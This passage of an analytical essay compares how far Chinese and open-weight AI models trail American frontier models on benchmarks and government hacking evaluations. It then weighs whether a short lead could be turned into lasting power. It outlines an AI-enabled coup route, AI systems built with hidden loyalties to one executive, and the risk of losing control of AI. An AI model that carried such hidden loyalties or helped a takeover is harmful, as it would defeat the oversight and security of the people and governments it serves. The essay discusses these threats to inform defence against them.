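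An increase from three months to four is therefore too small to show that closed models are increasing their lead. Individual tests provide somewhat better evidence of this. In spring 2026, open models performed about as well on eight private benchmarks as the best closed models of 8 to 10 months earlier. On nine public benchmarks, the lag was 4 to 6 months. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

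Badly hosted models may make the private figures a little too high. But public and private benchmarks moved in the same direction, which training for the public ones alone would not explain. A later test by Epoch AI, similar to a private benchmark, is consistent with this. It measured whether models could understand photos of IKEA furniture during assembly, and in September it found open models about seven months behind. The best score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant a large gap in ability.

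Open models also spread capability by letting people run them on their own computers, which their rank does not reflect. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The best open models take about half a year to catch up with the frontier, and those small enough to run privately on a desktop computer take perhaps twice as long.

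### Hacking tests

Governments have studied the open-weight lag most closely in hacking, because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its first public estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

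The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. At every level of difficulty, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated company networks. In one of these, an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking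 skill.

Kimi K3 later came closer to the leading closed models than GLM-5.2 had, but still trailed them. In a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The assessment didn't convert these results into a lag in months.

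Epoch AI's hacking index put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made a large jump in April, and AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat it. The best evidence so far came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model had repeated the jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

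Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November, so the lag was about four months for a Chinese model and five for a downloadable one. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". As with reasoning models, an unusually large advance did not give the leaders a longer lead than usual. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, though, so a difference between them could still appear on harder tasks.

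### Why neither simple story fits

Followers were closer to the leaders in 2026 than in 2023, so leads did not simply compound. They did not simply erode either, because six years of leaks, hiring and copying never brought China or the open-weight developers level on a broad index. Among the frontier companies, erosion describes the record fairly well, since OpenAI's longest stay in first place between December 2024 and May 2026 was under four months. But every company that took first place was American and had access to enormous amounts of money and compute.

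The gap probably tends to return to a level set by the difference in resources, as in the earlier example of a leader with a bigger research budget. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so it catches up quickly until it has copied most of what is available. This explanation is more plausible than feedback and diffusion staying exactly equal for years, which would be a strange coincidence.

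In early April 2026, Meta was at least 17 months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, because its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored below a version of Claude from October 2024. Meta then released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 and was only about two months behind. This recovery shows that falling far behind isn't necessarily permanent, whereas it would be if feedback mainly depended on a developer's own past models. But Meta had spent heavily on new staff and had plenty of chips, so a poorer follower might not be able to do the same.

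MiniMax made a similar jump with much less money. Its M3 model scored 19 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, and its M4, released in December, scored 47, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). M4 tied Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model until then.

### How growing budgets can hold a lag steady

A steady lag requires followers to improve as fast as the leader. Part of their improvement comes from using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet K2.5 scored 22 points higher. Followers have also used more compute. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with nearly three times the compute it used for V3, released 16 months earlier.

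In the earlier example of a tenfold compute gap, the follower stays 11 months behind if both budgets grow fourfold a year.

The lag also changes slowly even when one budget grows faster than the other. If the follower's budget only triples each year while the leader's still quadruples, the compute gap grows from 10-fold to almost 18-fold in two years. The lag increases only from 11 months to 14, because the leader's total effective compute grows so much each month.

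An increase in the lag of a month and a half per year would be very hard to detect in the Chinese releases, where the lag varied between about three and eight months from one model to the next. The compute gap could therefore be slowly widening even though the lag looks steady, because good releases and better copying could be hiding the effect.

By the same arithmetic, if the follower's budget stopped growing, its lag would rise by almost seven months in the first year. Much of the apparent erosion of the American lead has therefore depended on Chinese companies continuing to raise money from investors and governments and to obtain chips.

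### Research before and after automation

The record up to the summer of 2026 is also a poor test of the research feedback loop, because people still led nearly all the research behind the models it covers. Claude's share of Anthropic's research became substantial only between February and August, and developers need months to turn research into a finished model. Most of the models in the tables above therefore came from a period when AI mainly assisted human engineers.

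The models released since September are probably the first for which the loop could have made much difference, and three months of releases is a very short record. Followers may also get the same help later, in which case the lag could grow temporarily and then return to its old length.

At almost the same time, American companies also began to guard more carefully against distillation, and the rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November. The rule can hardly have affected any model released by early December. But if Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to faster research in America and how much to weaker diffusion. The distinction matters for how long a lead would last, because a government can reverse an export rule much more easily than a competitor can reverse a research feedback loop.

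### The wider gap at the end of 2026

Huxiu reports that the best Chinese model was 4 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. The gap jumped from 3 points to 12 in October because Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

The later increase from 12 points to 18 came from new models. By early December Fable 5.2 had 65 points, while Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* gives MiniMax's new model 47, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The open-weight gap was also 18 points by then, because Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro's parameters. Artificial Analysis still listed MiniMax-M4 as proprietary.

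A larger gap in points does not necessarily mean a longer lag, because the frontier may be improving faster. American developers released several strong models in November. At the recent pace of Anthropic's best models, a five-month lag equals about 12 ECI points, twice as many as before October 2025. The December hacking results support this explanation, because K3.1 Pro was only four or five months behind on those tests but trailed by 18 points on the general index.

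Hacking may be an exception, though. Moonshot may have trained especially hard for long computer tasks, and K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any Chinese model on Terminal-Bench, which tests similar skills. When version 5 launched, K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent on scientific research tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. The lag in science may therefore be much longer, but converting that difference into months would require running older American models on the same test.

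The late-2026 widening cannot yet be distinguished from earlier swings. It covers only about six weeks, during which the American companies released their new flagships first. DeepSeek once closed ten months of lag in one month. MiniMax says it is already working on M4.1 and expects it to narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, but does not promise to overtake that model.

A clearer answer should come in 2027. If a Chinese model reaches Fable 5.2's level between April and June, it will be five to seven months behind, which is normal. If none has done so by September, the lag will be at least ten months, longer than for any leading model in the first table since GPT-4. One long lag could still be chance, but two or three in a row, each longer than the last, would be the first good evidence in six years that the lead had begun to compound.

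## What a temporary lead can be turned into

From 2023 to 2025, American models led Chinese ones by an average of seven months. A lead of that length may be long enough to gain lasting power or far too short, depending on what the leader does with the time. If the leader can gain something that it keeps after rivals catch up, such as control of a government, its lead only has to last as long as gaining it takes, which is the conversion time.

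### Takeoff speed and the lag between projects

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, depends largely on how long takeoff lasts compared with the usual lag between rivals. Takeoff is the period in which machines go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's post on the book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. In past races for important technologies, the lag was typically a few months to a few years.

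With a six-month lead, a project would finish a week-long takeoff long before its closest rival started. It would be halfway through a year-long takeoff when the rival started, but only 2.5 percent of the way through a 20-year one. Bostrom therefore expected a fast takeoff to produce one dominant project and a slow one to produce several competitors, while a moderate one could go either way. We can't infer the speed of takeoff from the gradual progress of recent years, because takeoff begins only when AI reaches human level.

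During an intelligence explosion, a lead of months could amount to many generations of technology. Shulman (2011) thought a lead that large was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let a country safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against expecting a decisive advantage, because there may be no single level of capability that gives its owner control over everyone one level below. An AI at level 30 might overpower rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29, so reaching a particular level first would not be enough to control them.

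*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) uses the American nuclear monopoly as an example of an advantage that was too small. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't gain control of the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first and never tried to use them for conquest after the Second World War. Four years of sole possession therefore don't automatically bring dominance, though we can't tell from this example what a more ruthless leader would have achieved.

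### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. His argument starts from military history, where a 30-year lead in technology has probably been enough to defeat a rival since the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast, three years will bring as much change as 30 years did, and if it makes progress 100 times as fast, less than four months will. Companies already have technological leads of that length, and Kokotajlo thought one of them might keep its lead for a few years of takeoff.

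By this arithmetic, a seven-month lead would be worth 30 years of ordinary progress if progress became about 51 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company is three years ahead, and then ideas available to everyone make all projects progress 10 times as fast, the follower can cover the gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to extend its lead to 30 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

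The lag would stay the same if every project kept its ideas secret and sped up only through its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Shared ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then hardly grows as both speed up, so the second car can soon cover it in much less than three seconds.

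Kokotajlo still guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could take one over.

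### Seizing political control before others catch up

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could do this. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who will follow orders. AI that could do their jobs would remove that need. One route from a temporary lead to lasting control has four steps:

1. A company automates its AI research and moves well ahead of its competitors.
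2. Its executives, or the officials who oversee it, keep the most capable models for themselves.
3. They use those models to gain control of armed force, for example by hacking the army's autonomous weapons or secretly building their own.
4. Once in power, they replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.

The lead has to last through the third step. After that, the new rulers control the state and can use its powers against any company that catches up.

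Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite an estimate of how quickly the first step could produce a large lead, though they don't give a timetable for the whole process. The estimate is a 40 percent chance that software improvements in the first four months after full automation of AI research would equal three years of recent progress, roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The seizure of power could also be quick and require only a small force. The report's examples include the 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Groups this small succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene.

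Preparing for the coup could take much longer. Hacking autonomous weapons works only if the army already relies on them, and buying and deploying them may take years. A secret private army requires factories and materials that are hard to hide.

A company with a temporary lead could use its AI to design military systems that appear to obey the army but will obey one of the company's executives when told to. If nobody finds this hidden loyalty, the executive can use it years later, after competitors have caught up. A head of state may not need a technological lead at all, because an army could openly build its robots to obey the commander-in-chief above everyone else.

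The weakest premise is that armed forces will give AI systems enough power while leaving them open to command by one person or corruption by one company. Davidson and his co-authors expect military competition to push governments into deploying such systems too early. But governments can prevent much of the danger by buying from several independent developers, checking systems for hidden loyalties and dividing command among several officials. These safeguards are much harder to maintain if one developer is so far ahead that nobody else can check its work.

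### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also turn a lead into lasting power without a coup or a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines whether the leading country could eventually produce nearly all of the world's output, a far larger share than Britain had in the nineteenth century.

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes never change. AI and robots could change this by letting an economy turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

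Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where *Y₀* is starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world has 40 percent, and *k* is such that the first bloc's output would become infinite after ten years. Its share rises to only 67 percent after five years, but to 86 percent after nine and 98 percent about five weeks before the end. Infinite output is impossible, of course, so growth must slow at some point. If it slows early, the bloc never gets close to 98 percent.

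The argument requires the leader to do the following:

1. Build enough AI and robots for growth to keep accelerating.
2. Reach more than half of world output, alone or with allies.
3. Stop other countries from copying its technology, and limit trade that would help them keep up.
4. Claim resources that nobody owns, mostly in space, before growth reaches its limits and others catch up.

The second step is necessary because the other countries can trade with one another. If the United States has 25 percent of world output and the rest form a bloc with 75 percent, the larger bloc will outgrow America. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Davidson estimates that an increase like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would raise America's own share to about 70 percent, although Britain's rise took generations.

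Even fast growth would take years to produce this kind of dominance. Davidson estimates that after AI matches people at all work, the stock of machines and other physical capital might double about once a year. If the leading bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and doubles its output every year while everyone else doubles theirs every two years, it needs about 12 years to reach 99 percent.

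Davidson is least sure whether a leader could prevent copying. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German manufacturer could use it to build advanced robots in Germany, and Germany could tax the profits. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if America and its allies agreed to exclude authoritarian countries. Taking resources in space could then make a temporary lead permanent, though a country with 60 percent of output might be able to claim only 60 percent of them.

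Kokotajlo thinks copying would be much too slow. In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that even if the leader were progressing 100 times as fast as before, engineers would still take months to dissect a new product, and it would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too. They eventually realized that Kokotajlo was assuming the countries behind the leader had no comparable AI, while Davidson was assuming they could buy it from the leader or would soon build their own. Davidson accepted that a six-month lag could make copying too slow in a very fast software explosion.

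A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world, because it would start with much less. Davidson imagines one that buys $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If it had nine months before others matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to overtake theirs. With seven months, it would have to double every 25 days. At one doubling a year, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. Davidson later decided that its chances were somewhat better than this, because its AI would keep improving before the nine months began, but he still thinks it is unlikely to succeed.

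The company would also have to keep its property. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano argued that governments would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant company's assets than to let it take everyone else's.

### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, far more by spreading it through their whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the stronger industrial power. Over decades, the United States had spread new ways of making machines across many industries and trained large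 numbers of ordinary engineers to use them.

If AI follows the same pattern, a country whose models are seven months behind could still gain more from AI than the leader does. It would need more engineers who can apply AI and more companies willing to change how they work.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to expect slow adoption of AI. After researchers find a new method, companies must turn it into products, customers must learn to use them, and organisations must change their routines and rules. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

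Military power may also depend on wide adoption. Ding, in work with Allan Dafoe summarised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, doubts that a country can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. It would need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and a better model can't replace the factories that make them.

These arguments are strong against the idea that a country could outgrow the world in a few months. They would be weaker if AI could do a whole job by itself, because companies could use it without retraining their staff. Even then, building factories and power stations would take time. Ding's history is much less relevant to coups, because a group that wants to control one government needs a few systems in the right places and doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

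### What rivals can do during the lead

Rivals can respond while a leader is converting its advantage, starting with bargaining. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a leader would want its help to build more. Davidson points out in the LessWrong discussion that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff or hire its suppliers. Davidson replies that even with the suppliers' help, replacing ASML's machines would take many months, which a leader with a short lead doesn't have.

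Rivals can also steal the leader's model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A successful theft would eliminate the lag in a day, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

If bargaining and theft fail, a rival government might attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that seemed close to a decisive advantage would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. States would not seek dominance if they all expected this response.

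Deterrence depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time and being able to damage it. Better algorithms are harder to destroy than data centres, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to delay progress rather than stop it permanently. They add that an attack could lead to a wider war.

Nuclear weapons are the most important obstacle to dominating another great power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. In an exchange with Davidson, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment makes the same objection to the idea that a country could become dominant by outgrowing the rest of the world. He notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, but America can't dominate either country.

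AI might eventually help a leader find a rival's missiles or disable the networks that control them. But as Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, a country can't test a first strike on its target beforehand. If a strike destroyed 95 percent of a rival's 300 warheads, 15 would be left. Davidson accepts that he should have discussed deterrence, but expects a large enough economic lead to bring technology that could overcome it. That would probably take far longer than a few months.

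### Seven months against three conversion times

The table compares a seven-month lag with three possible conversion times. The examples are rough guesses about what might take that long.

| Conversion time | Possible use of the lead | Leader's progress when the follower reaches its starting capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Hacking or taking command of weapons that are already in use | Finished four months earlier |
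| 2 years | Designing and mass-producing new weapons | 29 percent complete |
| 10 years | Spreading AI through an economy | 6 percent complete |

Only the three-month plan fits within the seven-month lead. To finish the others in that time, AI would have to make the work about 3.4 times as fast for the two-year plan and 17 times as fast for the ten-year plan. That may be possible for designing weapons but is much harder for building factories.

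A seven-month lead could still matter in a two-year weapons project. If the follower starts the same project seven months later and works at the same pace, the leader will have the weapons seven months before the follower and must decide whether to use them in that time. The United States was in this position for four years after 1945. The follower also reaches the leader's starting capability 17 months before the leader finishes, and can use that time to spy, form alliances or prepare a defence.

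A leader can gain more time than the measured lag by using a model privately before releasing it. If the measured lag is seven months and the leader keeps its model to itself for four months, it might have 11 months, provided the follower releases its own models immediately. But the leader would need some of that time to find out what its model can do and decide to act. A leader with only three months would also have little time to check that the AI obeys it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that very fast progress makes losing control of AI more likely, and if control were lost, nobody would have gained a decisive advantage.

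### A company's lead and a country's lead

No American company has a seven-month lead over all its competitors, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are often within weeks of one another. If one company's executives attempted a three-month takeover, other companies would probably have models good enough to help the government detect or resist it.

Companies own the leading American models, so the government has to buy or demand access to them. These companies also want to sell to foreigners, and competition between them lowers prices abroad, which helps other countries get more of the benefits. This makes it harder for the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, even if American models stay well ahead.

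A government could get more control by merging the companies' research into one national project. The government would then hold the whole seven-month lead over China, and perhaps a longer one if it pooled the companies' chips and guarded their secrets better. Kokotajlo expects that a leading company might lobby for such a merger, presenting it as a way to beat China while making sure its own leaders or models were in charge.

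But the merger would also remove the competing companies that could expose or resist a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against a takeover from within.
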